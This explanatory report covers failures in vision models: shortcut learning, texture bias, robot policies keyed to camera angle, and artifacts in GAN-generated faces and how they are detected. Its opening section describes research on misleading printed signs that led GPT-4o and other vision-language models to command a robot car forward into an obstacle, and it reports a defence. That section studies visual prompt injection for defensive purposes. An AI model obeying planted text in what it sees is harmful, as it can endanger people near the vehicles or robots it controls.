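In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading printed instructions on DriveLM, a research system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about a scene and then for an action. With the instructions in view, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the intended action 81.8% of the time. The researchers also tested a small robot car with an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o wrongly issued a command to proceed in 4.3% of trials without a sign and in 87.8% or 92.5% with one, depending on where the sign was. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17.4% to between 42% and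 54%. Some plain signs did not work, and GPT-4o correctly kept waiting for pedestrians.

GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that it recognised what was in the scene but still made the wrong decision. In one case it identified the obstacle, read the sign correctly, mentioned the risk of a collision and then took the sign as permission to go. Such explanations are an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, but this one contained all the information needed to decide to stop. Burbano and colleagues even attribute GPT-4o's greater susceptibility on unfamiliar scenes to its better reading ability.

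Printed text can also cause errors when a model doesn't follow what it says. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% when misleading text was in view. But *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest on driving questions in which meaningless strings of characters did more damage than meaningful words. So a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model followed the text or was distracted by it.

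Engineers can't remove all text from the camera picture, because that would remove real signs too. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "turn right" sign, which might direct a car around a roadblock or off a cliff. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly on image editing and household tasks. The models often ignored helpful signs, and those with better spatial perception were more likely to follow harmful signs than helpful ones. The researchers then separated reading signs from deciding whether to trust them, which preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

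None of these experiments involved a commercial car. Waymo's vision-language model, for instance, doesn't drive the car alone, so a result from a robot controlled directly by GPT-4o may not apply to Waymo's cars.

### From chosen signs to ordinary roads

The sticker experiments measure how often a system fails on signs designed to make it fail. Converting that into a failure rate per mile would require knowing how often such signs occur, and they are probably very rare on ordinary roads. Dirt, snow and real graffiti often alter signs, but they are not designed to exploit a network's weaknesses. Eykholt and colleagues compared signs bearing their stickers with clean signs. Testing signs with ordinary graffiti over the same area as well would show how much of the effect came from the stickers' design and how much from covering part of the sign.

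The billboard and T-shirt cases are more relevant to everyday driving than the altered signs, because nobody designed them around a particular network. But they are anecdotes that spread because they were funny, and nobody counted the billboards that Teslas passed without braking. They do show that a picture of a stop sign could stop a car with no post or junction nearby. Tesla's rolling stops came from a programmed setting and copied driving habits, so the results with altered signs don't show how often its cars obey real ones.

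A more useful test would show a car the same printed sign on a post, in a road worker's hand, on a shirt and on a billboard, at the same distance and in the same light. If the car responded the same way to all four, its software would probably be relying on the sign's appearance alone. If it stopped for the signs on the post and in the worker's hand but drove past the billboard, it would have to be using some cue about who the sign was meant for.

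## Image recognisers that rely on texture and background: why training rewards shortcuts

An experimenter can find out which of two cues a network relies on by making them conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues did this with photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). One of their pictures shows the outline of a cat filled with the wrinkled skin of an elephant. People still call it a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled it an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

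### Shape against texture

The experiment used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a picture and combine the results layer by layer. If most kinds of object have a distinctive surface texture, such a network could do well without using outlines. Many researchers assumed instead that these networks combine edges into parts, and parts into whole outlines.

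Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The original object and texture images came from 16 categories, including bear, bicycle and knife, and all four networks had classified each image correctly before it was combined with another. Volunteers saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

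Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. That result is harder to interpret, because line drawings look unlike almost anything in ImageNet and the networks may have done badly simply because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers gave more weight to the repainted pictures because they look more like photographs.

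They then re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the network trained on the original images. The same design could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs had not required it.

A network called BagNet-9 can only add up evidence from patches nine pixels wide, so it cannot learn an outline. Its top five answers still included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When the researchers trained and tested both networks on the repainted pictures, the figures fell to 10.0% for BagNet-9 and 79.0% for ResNet-50.

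Networks that learned from shape also generalised better to other kinds of pictures. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary ones, while the one trained on ordinary pictures scored 16.4% on repainted ones. The first network also coped better with almost every distortion tested, except blurring.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Networks can also fail when every cue is genuine and only the viewpoint changes. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They placed each on a plain background because a classifier can sometimes guess the label from the background alone.

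Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects stood at common angles. When the researchers chose the position and rotation at random, its accuracy on the median object was 3.09%. A tilt of about eight degrees could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The 3% figure exaggerates the practical problem. Random poses include school buses upside down in mid-air or so far away that they cover few pixels, and the correct answers clustered at close range. But vehicles do overturn, and a driver would still recognise a school bus on its side.

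Alcorn and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 failed on 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it sounds, because if ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of random poses, it would fail on about 97% of these even if the two models' errors were unrelated.

To try to fix this, the researchers added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data, but the new network still did not generalise well to other objects of the same kinds. It had apparently learned what those particular objects look like from odd angles, but not how the appearance of a bus changes as it turns.

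### Why the easier cue comes first

A small example shows why training favours such cues. Suppose a model must give each picture a label y, either +1 or −1, using two cues. Cue A is faint but never wrong, and its value is always 0.1 × y. Cue B has size 1, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. A could stand for an object's outline and B for its texture. The model computes

score = a × A + b × B

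and answers +1 if the score is positive. Both weights, a and b, start at zero. Logistic training, the standard method here, adjusts them to lower the average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)). The gradient measures how strongly the data push each weight upwards. At the start, the model gives both labels a probability of one half, and the push on each weight is half the average of the label times the cue:

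for A: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

for B: 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45.

The model therefore learns B nine times as fast. Because B's values are also ten times as large, B contributes 90 times as much to the score and effectively determines the model's answer.

| Test pictures | Accuracy early in training | Accuracy after very long training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training pictures | 95% | 100% |
| B random | 50% | 100% |
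| B reversed, so that it is right 5% of the time | 5% | 100% |
| B missing (set to zero) | 100% | 100% |

The model would look good to an engineer who checked only the first row. In the last row, where B is absent, even a tiny weight on A is enough to give the right answer, though with very little confidence.

Very long training favours A because it is the only cue that separates all the data, but progress is slow. Once b reaches about 2.9, the model gives B's answer a probability of 95%, which is how often B is right. By then, the push on a has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0095. With steps of size 1, the model reaches 95% accuracy after one step but needs roughly 2,400 steps before A outweighs B.

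Real networks may never come to rely on a cue like A. Engineers often stop training when accuracy on new pictures stops improving, and in the example it stays at 95% for more than two thousand steps. They also commonly add a penalty on large weights, and A needs a large weight because its values are small. In the example, with a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²), the network relies on B permanently if λ is above about 0.0003. A large network can also memorise the 5% of training pictures where B is wrong, which leaves no errors for it to fix by learning A. A faint cue in a real photograph would also be noisy, unlike A.

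Some networks rely on a shortcut at first and switch to shape later. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on Colored-MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which the colour usually indicates the right answer. The network learned colour almost immediately and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made it rely more on colour, while training on smaller batches of pictures made it rely less. Their explanation assumes that separate parts of the network handle colour and shape, which may not be true of larger networks.

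### Simple cues and starved gradients

Cue A is hard to learn because it is faint, but in photographs the better cue is more often hard to learn because it is complicated. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. With their simplest cue, a single threshold separates positive examples from negative ones. With a complicated cue, the two kinds alternate in seven bands, so a network needs several thresholds.

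In one experiment, researchers gave networks a simple cue that could reach 95% accuracy and 49 complicated cues that were each always right. The networks scored 94% to 95% on fresh examples. When the researchers scrambled the simple cue, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the other 49. Networks trained without the simple cue scored 100%, which shows that they could learn from the complicated ones. The networks trained with the simple cue scored at least 98% on their training examples, more than that cue allows, which suggests that they had memorised many of the exceptions.

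Shah and colleagues found the same with pictures that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures perfectly using the digit alone, and swapping the photographs made no difference. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar bias on joined pictures. It also reports signs that training can erase complicated features that a network had by chance at the start.

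Simplicity bias concerns which cue a network tends to learn, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers a reason why the network then fails to learn the others. An example the network already classifies correctly and with confidence adds almost nothing to the gradient, so once one cue handles nearly all the examples, little gradient remains to drive further learning. The fall from 0.05 to 0.0095 is a mild case of this. If B had always been right, the push on a would have kept shrinking towards zero.

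The paper gives the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can get every answer right by following the arrows. Learning to do this is harmless in itself, but the network then makes no errors from which it could learn chess.

Gradient starvation also makes networks less accurate for uncommon groups of people. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people in the training pictures were women, and only 0.85% of the pictures showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, so it had evidently used gender as a cue for hair colour. The researchers then penalised large outputs, which limits the network's confidence and keeps the gradient from shrinking as much. Accuracy for blond men rose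 to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

Longer training did not help in *Gradient Starvation*'s test on coloured digits. After a thousand passes through the data, the network had 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% on digits with the colours mostly reversed. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the labels may explain the difference. Li and colleagues define the intended cue as one that is always right. In *Gradient Starvation*, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape, the intended cue, could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80% to 90%. Colour was the better cue on the training data, so nothing in ordinary training pushed the network away from it.

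Penalising large outputs raised accuracy on the reversed colours to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey pictures. However, the researchers used the reversed pictures to choose the settings, which an engineer can't do without knowing in advance how conditions will change.

### Equal on the usual test, different under stress

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet to test whether the data alone determines which cues a network uses. If it does, networks trained in the same way should have the same weaknesses. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training.

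The copies scored almost identically on the usual test, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, most copies scored between about 15% and 24%. A copy's score on the usual pictures barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

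The copies also made different mistakes. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the standard test pictures and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in less usual settings and positions. Part of that gap comes from the choice of categories, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of the standard pictures in the categories shared with ObjectNet.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training task does not determine which of many equally accurate solutions the network will reach. This differs from the coloured digits, where the misleading cue was the better predictor in training. To tell the solutions apart, engineers need a test in which the cues no longer occur together. The same applies to software that detects generated images. Larger training sets reduce the problem without removing it. A bigger network first trained on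 300 million pictures scored 55.5% on the pixelated test images, but its copies' scores still varied eight times as much on those as on the usual test.

### Are these networks really biased towards texture?

Later networks rely much more on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on about four billion images and then refined on ImageNet. On the pictures with conflicting cues, one version chose the shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The network's size, data and design were all unusual, so it is hard to say which mattered most. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced the bias mainly to the training objective and to the ways engineers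 alter pictures during training, rather than to the network's design.

Burgert and colleagues also question whether the original experiment measured texture at all. The elephant skin and other textures also contained colour and small pieces of outline. Style transfer spread the textures over the background as well as the object, so texture covered a larger area than the shape. The volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

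They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 pictures from the same 16 categories and replaced the icons with written names. Twenty people took part. The researchers cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

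| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when texture was removed, whereas a network that relied mostly on texture should have failed. It lost far more accuracy when shuffling broke up parts such as ears and wheels. Better training more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept under that shuffling, and CLIP was close to human performance in every column.

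This test has weaknesses too. The smoothing left about half of the texture in place, by the researchers' own measures. Shuffling creates hard edges between the pieces, which may cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to shape. The researchers also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the set may favour that network.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because a model can follow one cue over another and still do well without it. In the example with cues A and B, the early model is right 5% of the time when B is reversed and 100% of the time when B is missing. Reversing B therefore makes the model look completely dependent on it, while removing B makes the cue look almost irrelevant. Similarly, ResNet-50 may follow elephant skin when it contradicts a cat's outline, yet still do fairly well when the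 skin is blurred.

The evidence that older networks are especially drawn to texture is therefore weaker than it was in 2018. There is still strong evidence that they depend too heavily on small local details, because the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy in a test where people lost a quarter. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. Relying on texture makes sense for aerial and satellite images, since a field has a typical surface but no typical outline.

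### Where in a network a shortcut forms

A network that follows the wrong cue may have failed to encode the right one, or it may encode both and use only one. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found a way to tell these cases apart. They trained two versions of a network side by side, one on clean data and one on data with a misleading cue. The versions shared some layers, which learned from only one kind of data, and they varied which layers were shared.

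One of their tests used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The background was random in the clean data but almost always matched the kind of bird in the misleading data. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, misclassified 2.1% of clean test pictures after training on the clean data and 18.2% after training on the misleading data. The researchers also tested small watermarks in the corner of a picture and the link between gender and hair colour.

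Several layers contributed to the shortcut. The misleading cue was encoded mostly before the last layer, at a depth that varied by cue, with watermarks tending to appear earlier and gender later. The right cue was lost mostly at the end of the network, and the final layer alone accounted for 67% to 88% of that loss when the misleading cue was most reliable.

These figures imply that the network still held much of the right information but its final layer failed to use it. For the birds, retraining only that layer on clean data would cut the error rate from 18.2% to about 7.5%, even though every earlier layer had learned from misleading data. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a network never encoded the right cue. But these networks had already learned useful features from ImageNet before the experiment, and a network trained only on misleading data might have less to recover.

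### Robots that follow the camera angle

Shortcuts also arise in networks that control robots. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. Three had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot tasks. When the researchers told them to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation, all three reached for a can of Coke instead.

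The training data contained both tasks, but different laboratories had recorded them. Each laboratory tends to have its own room, camera position and set of tasks, so the look of the scene reveals which tasks are likely. In training, a network can then choose the right movement without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues worked out how strong this link is for two sets of recordings that share no viewpoints and no tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between viewpoint and task is

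4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, C is zero and the link is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each set has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, each of the four contributions is 2 bits. C is then 8, and the link falls to 1/3.

The researchers confirmed the effect on a real robot arm with π0, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data. They trained it further on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the arm carried out the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with such new pairings. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%. Using software to generate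 the missing views instead raised it to 55%.

The third object helped because it appeared with both viewpoints, so the viewpoint alone no longer determined the correct action. Adding variety without such overlap can make results worse. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but had no two tasks share a viewpoint, and success on new pairings fell to zero.

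## Errors in faces made by early generators: earrings, teeth, pupils and water-drop marks

Like other image classifiers, the discriminator in a GAN can rely on some cues and neglect others, and training removes only the errors it detects. GAN faces from 2018 to 2021 therefore often had convincing skin and hair but also errors that were visible when zoomed in, such as mismatched earrings, glasses that changed shape from one side of the nose to the other, and background shapes that resembled no real object.

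Many of the best-known generated faces came from StyleGAN, a series of models from the chip company NVIDIA. The first version appeared in 2018, StyleGAN2 in 2019 and StyleGAN3 in 2021. Some of the errors no longer occur, but others persisted through several redesigns.

| Error | Where researchers found it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Marks like drops of water | StyleGAN | StyleGAN2 removed them |
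| Eyes of different colours, lopsided faces | StyleGAN | Largely gone in StyleGAN2 |
| Teeth that don't follow the head as it turns | StyleGAN | Still present in StyleGAN3 |
| Hair and skin texture fixed to the pixel grid | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 removed it |
| Different reflections in the two eyes | StyleGAN2 | Found again in a 2024 study of generated faces |
| Pupils with ragged outlines | StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and other GANs | Still on a 2024 list of signs of AI images |
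| Unmatched earrings | Three older GANs | None in a sample of GPT-5 images |

### What the GAN objective rewards

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the training of a GAN as a contest over a single quantity:

min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Here x is a real photograph, z is a set of random numbers and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from them. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it.

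In principle, the objective rewards consistency, even though its formula has no terms for eyes, ears or light. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the total reaches its lowest value, −log 4 or about −1.386, only when generated pictures have exactly the same distribution as real ones. If real people nearly always wear matching earrings, a perfect generator must nearly always draw matching earrings too.

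The proof that the generator learns to match real pictures assumes a perfect discriminator, which gives each picture a score of p/(p + g), where p is how common the picture is among real pictures and g is how common it is among generated ones. Training against a limited discriminator can fail to push the generator to match earrings. Suppose half of all people wear two hoops and half wear two studs, while the generator picks a hoop or a stud at random for each ear. Half of its faces then have an unmatched pair.

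| Discriminator | Score for a matched pair | Score for an unmatched pair | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges one ear at a time | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1.386 |
| Compares the two ears | 2/3 | 0 | −0.955 |

Each ear by itself looks real, with a hoop half the time and a stud half the time. The discriminator in the first row therefore can't tell the generated faces from photographs, and the objective is already at its minimum. In the second row, the generator can still lower the total by about 0.43 if it learns to draw matching pairs.

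A real discriminator falls between the two. It receives the whole picture, so it could compare the ears, but it would have to combine details that are hundreds of pixels apart and that many training photographs don't show.

### The water-drop marks

Most images from the first StyleGAN contained a blob resembling a drop of water. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found the blob inside the network even when it was hard to see in the finished picture. They traced it to a step called normalisation.

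StyleGAN builds a picture in layers, starting from a grid of 4 × 4 cells and repeatedly doubling the resolution. Each layer contains many feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a pattern is present at each place. Normalisation subtracts each map's mean from its values and divides the result by that map's standard deviation. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range, but it can erase useful information about how strong one map was compared with another.

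The network can get around this with a large spike. In a map of 64 × 64 = 4,096 values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, changing a single value to 111 raises the standard deviation to about 2, so normalisation halves all the other values. The height of the spike therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map, and the spike appears in the picture as a drop.

Karras and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but the evidence for it is good. The drops start to form at a resolution of about 64 × 64 and appear in every feature map from there on. The drop was missing from roughly one image in a thousand, and those images were severely corrupted, as we would expect if the network depended on it. When the researchers removed the normalisation step, the drops disappeared completely.

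StyleGAN2 uses a different step, which divides a layer's weights w by

σ = √(Σ w²).

This is the standard deviation that the layer's output would have if its inputs were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1. It doesn't depend on the values in the map, so a spike can no longer change it. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, hardly changed, going from 4.40 to 4.39.

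*Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the water-drop marks to the architecture, which it found to promote runaway growth in some of the network's values. The marks therefore reveal almost nothing about what StyleGAN had learned about faces.

### Teeth that stayed in place

Some errors appear only in motion. A user can make a generated head turn by gradually changing the generator's input. In the first StyleGAN, the teeth often stayed aligned with the camera as the head turned, then jumped to a new position.

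Karras and colleagues suspected progressive growing, a training method that begins with tiny pictures and adds layers for higher resolutions one at a time. StyleGAN began at 8 × 8 pixels. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Each layer is the last one for a while, so it has to produce the finest detail that its grid can hold.
2. The layer still produces this fine detail after engineers add more layers on top of it.
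3. Detail as fine as the grid belongs to particular cells and can't slide smoothly from one to the next.
4. Later layers place features such as teeth according to this detail, so the teeth stay where they are until the detail moves to another cell.

For example, a layer of 32 × 32 cells might determine where the teeth go in a picture 1,024 pixels wide. Each cell would cover 32 pixels of the width, so the teeth may not move at all when the mouth moves by 10 pixels, and may jump by 32 when it moves a few more.

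The researchers found much more fine detail in the middle layers of networks trained this way, which supports the explanation without proving it. StyleGAN2 has all its layers from the start, and each resolution adds its own contribution to the final picture. Training still concentrates on the coarse layers first, though the design doesn't require this. FID improved from 4.34 to 3.31, but nearly all of that gain came from new network designs introduced at the same time, since removing progressive growing from the old designs only lowered it to 4.32.

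The new design did not fully solve the problem. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), who introduced StyleGAN3 in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, report that the teeth still moved incorrectly when the head turned. They suspect that the discriminator accidentally gives higher scores to faces whose front teeth are at certain pixels. It could easily learn this shortcut because the standard set of training portraits is cropped around the face and rotated so that heads are upright, which puts the front teeth in much the same place in most pictures.

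### Texture that stuck to the pixel grid

StyleGAN2 had a similar fault in hair and skin. When a head moved, much of the fine texture stayed at the same pixels instead of moving with it.

The cause is aliasing, in which a grid too coarse for a fine pattern records a false, coarser one. A grid can represent waves only up to half its sampling rate, so eight samples across a picture can capture at most four waves. If the picture contains seven waves, the samples can have the same values as samples of a single wave.

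Karras, Aittala and colleagues found two sources of aliasing in ordinary generators. When a layer enlarges a feature map, it leaves faint traces of the old cells. The network also applies a function to each value, typically one that shrinks negative numbers or sets them to zero. This puts sharp corners into smooth waves, and the corners contain frequencies too high for the grid to represent. The resulting false patterns line up with the pixels, so they carry information about position. Training can amplify them from layer to layer until the network uses them to place hair and pores.

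To demonstrate the fault, the researchers averaged many pictures made from slightly different inputs. If fur moves with the animal, the average should be blurred everywhere, but in StyleGAN2 much of the fur stayed sharp.

StyleGAN3 temporarily enlarges each map before applying the function, then filters out the frequencies that the normal grid can't hold. Its designers also removed other clues to position, such as the random noise that StyleGAN2 added pixel by pixel, and extended the maps beyond the picture's edges. To measure the effect, they shifted the generator's internal input and compared the new picture with a shifted copy of the old one. On unaligned portraits, the typical difference fell from about 16% of the full brightness range to about 0.06%.

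On the same portraits, FID improved only from 3.79 to 3.66, so the standard score barely reflected a fault that is obvious in a video. It can also fail to reflect errors in still pictures. FID compares pictures using features from an ImageNet classifier, and Karras, Laine and colleagues suggest that it inherits such classifiers' disputed bias towards texture. They show two cat generators with the same FID, 8.53, one of which drew cat-shaped objects more often. Engineers who chose generators by FID alone could easily have overlooked errors of shape.

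### Regular patterns from enlarging a picture

Enlargement can also leave a visible pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain the cause with a common operation in which each cell of a small grid adds its value to several pixels of a larger one. The number of pixels is the kernel size, and the distance between the starting points of neighbouring cells is the stride. With a kernel of 3 and a stride of 2, four cells A to D contribute to nine pixels:

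| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing cells | A | A | A, B | B | B, C | C | C, D | D | D |
| Number of contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the ends, the pixels alternate between receiving two contributions and one. If all the cells and weights equal 1, a plain grey area becomes a row of stripes. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others two or one. This uneven pattern produces a checkerboard.

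Training can cancel the stripes. If the kernel's three weights are a, b and c, then in a plain area the pixels with two contributions receive a + c and the others receive b, so the stripes vanish when a + c = b. But a real layer has many kernels that must work together, and Odena and colleagues found that networks have difficulty avoiding the pattern completely.

The pattern also appears in networks with random weights, before any training, so it can't be evidence of what a network has learned. A kernel of size 4 gives each pixel away from the ends two contributions, which helps reduce the pattern. In the researchers' tests, the pattern disappeared when they enlarged the map by copying each cell and then applied an ordinary convolution.

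### Traces in the frequency spectrum

A computer can find the stripes even when they are too faint to see. The sequence 2, 1, 2, 1 equals a constant 1.5 plus a wave of height 0.5 that repeats every two pixels. A frequency spectrum shows how much of a picture consists of waves of each length, and a regular pattern appears in it as a sharp peak. If the same pattern arises in a layer that comes one doubling earlier, it repeats every four pixels in the finished picture.

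Ricard Durall and colleagues showed in *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) that common enlargement methods distort high frequencies, so the generators they tested failed to reproduce the spectrum of real photographs. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues found similar traces across different GAN designs, training sets and resolutions in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), and also attributed them to enlargement, which every GAN of the time used.

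Engineers have since removed part of the problem. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites evidence that changing how the last stage enlarges the image largely corrects the high frequencies. But it also describes a small rise at the very end of the spectrum that remains in many generators using the improved method. It attributes this rise to the functions that networks apply to each value, which were also one of the sources of aliasing in StyleGAN2. StyleGAN3's spectrum closely matches that of its training photographs.

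Sources disagree about how much the regular traces left by early GANs persist in current generators. *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that newer models have effectively suppressed them, and that diffusion models lack the typical clusters of high-frequency energy. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) found strong peaks in images from every generator in Wild, a recently released collection, typically at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. The difference may be partly due to method, because peaks are easier to find in the noise left after a picture's main content is removed. The traces seem to have become weaker and more varied without disappearing.

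Diffusion models leave these spectral peaks because many work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then enlarges. According to *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, even a real photograph acquires similar traces when such a model compresses and decodes it. The peaks therefore show that a picture has passed through a certain kind of decoder, but not that a model generated it. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports further traces at medium and low frequencies, which are also invisible to the eye.

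*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) notes that JPEG compression, blurring and resizing can weaken or remove traces of this kind, and many websites compress or resize uploaded pictures.

### Measuring reflections and pupils

Reflections and pupils are more closely related to the content of a face. When a person looks at a camera and the lights are fairly far away, both eyes reflect the same scene. The Buffalo team behind *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* compared the reflections automatically. Their program finds the bright spots on each cornea, places one set over the other and calculates

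overlap = (pixels bright in both eyes) / (pixels bright in either eye).

Identical reflections score 1. If each eye has a reflection of 20 pixels and 15 of them coincide, the score is 15/25 = 0.6. Real faces generally scored much higher than StyleGAN2 faces, whose two eyes could have reflections that differed in number or shape.

In *Eyes Tell All*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) measured the shape of pupils. A healthy pupil is round, and from an angle it looks like an ellipse. Their program traces each pupil, fits the closest ellipse and measures how well the two outlines agree. The pupils in faces generated by StyleGAN2 often had ragged edges.

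*GAN-generated Faces Detection* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) collects the results of these and similar studies and gives each as an area under the curve (AUC). For reflections, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real face scores higher than a randomly chosen generated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Cue | Real faces | Generated faces | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
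| Eye colour | 1,000 | 1,000 from ProGAN and 1,000 from Glow | 0.70–0.85 |
| Positions of facial features | At least 50,000 | 25,000 from ProGAN | 0.91–0.94 |
| Reflections | 500 | 500 from StyleGAN2 | 0.94 |
| Pupil shape | 1,600 | 1,600 from StyleGAN2 | 0.91 |

ProGAN was StyleGAN's predecessor, and Glow is a different type of generator. The university's press release, Bankhead's *How to spot deepfakes?* (2021), called the reflection tool "94% effective", which readers could easily take to mean that it classified 94% of faces correctly. The figure was an AUC of 0.94, which corresponds to about 86% correct if the scores of real and generated faces follow bell curves of equal width. Among 1,000 profile pictures, 10 of them generated, such a tool would catch about nine of the generated ones but also flag about 135 real people.

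The press release also suggests that reflections may differ because the generator combines many photographs. This is misleading, because a GAN doesn't assemble a face from pieces of photographs.

Both methods work only on suitable pictures. The reflections in a real person's two eyes differ when a lamp is close to the face or its light reaches only one eye, and some portraits have no reflections at all. The pupil study included only images from which the program could extract the pupils, so its AUC doesn't cover faces with closed, hidden or blurred eyes. Some eye diseases also make real pupils irregular. *Eyes Tell All* describes ragged pupils as universal among known GANs, but for GANs other than StyleGAN2 its only evidence is a few example pictures.

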